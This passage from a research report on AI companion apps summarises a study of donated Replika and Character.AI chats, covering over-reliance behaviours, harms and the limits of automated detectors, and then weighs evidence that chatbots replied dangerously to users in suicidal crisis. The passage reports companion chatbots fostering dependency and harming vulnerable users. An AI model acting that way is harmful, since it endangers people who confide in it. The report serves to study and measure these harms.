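In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied real conversations from the Replika and Character.AI users whom Hwang and colleagues had surveyed. Removing pure role-play left 114 transcripts from 110 adults. Three to five people labelled each transcript for 14 behaviours related to emotional over-reliance and 35 kinds of harm, and a label counted only if most of them agreed.

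At least one of the behaviours appeared in 63.2% of transcripts, but the two most common were relatively mild. These were sharing details of one's private life and treating the AI as a genuine companion, which included asking a character about its "life as a spy". Claims that only the AI could meet the user's needs appeared in five transcripts, and compulsive return to the app in one. Five transcripts contained 61% of the messages that showed any of the behaviours, much as a small group of ChatGPT users accounted for the most emotional conversations.

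Signs of harm linked to the AI appeared in 10.5% of transcripts, representing at most 12 people. With so few cases, the true rate among similar donors could be about 6% to 18%. Most of the harms were negative feelings or dependency, though one transcript involved a divorce. Harm that users never write about is also missing from transcripts, and people in crisis may be the least willing to donate their chats.

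Nguyen and colleagues then tested whether AI models could find the 14 behaviours automatically. The models met the researchers' standard for 12. They failed on compulsive return and on saying that one no longer needs to talk to other people, which are among the most worrying behaviours but had only six examples between them.

The successes would also look less impressive on a live app, where real examples are much rarer than in the test sets. To compare behaviours fairly, the researchers included one true example for every four others. In the full data, users deferred to the AI on emotional matters in only 87 of 12,726 messages. A detector that caught 95% of these and wrongly flagged 2% of other messages would be close to the best score for this behaviour, and about 92% of its flags in the test set would be correct. Across all the messages, it would correctly flag about 83 and wrongly flag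 about 253, so only a quarter of its flags would be correct. The real result might be somewhat better, because the researchers deliberately chose half of the false examples to be hard to tell apart from the true ones.

Human labels on real chats make this a better guide to users than CoMPASS, but only for adults who agreed to share.

### Whether these harms occur, and how often

Tests, forum posts and company logs all indicate that people in suicidal crisis confide in deployed chatbots and that some chatbots have replied dangerously. It is harder to establish whether a chatbot has caused a death, because chat records can show what the chatbot wrote but not whether the person would otherwise have lived. Singh and colleagues cite lawsuits over the suicides of two boys, aged 14 and 16, and OpenAI said in February 2026 that a California court had combined several mental health cases against it.

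Some users have probably also drawn back from suicide after talking to a companion, as the 30 students said they did. The same chatbot can help some users and harm others. Suppose ChatGPT helped 5% of the 1.5 million people who may show signs of suicidal planning in a week and made things worse for 1%. It would help 75,000 people and harm 15,000, so the average effect would be good despite the serious harm. Nobody knows the real percentages, or even which is larger, and they could be different on a romance app.

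OpenAI could get much closer to an answer by randomising who first receives its next update to how ChatGPT handles a crisis. Two groups of 78,000 people would together make up less than 0.02% of its weekly users. OpenAI would have to measure the result outside the chats, through follow-up surveys or health records with people's consent. Otherwise, an update that made people stop confiding in ChatGPT would look like one that made them safer.
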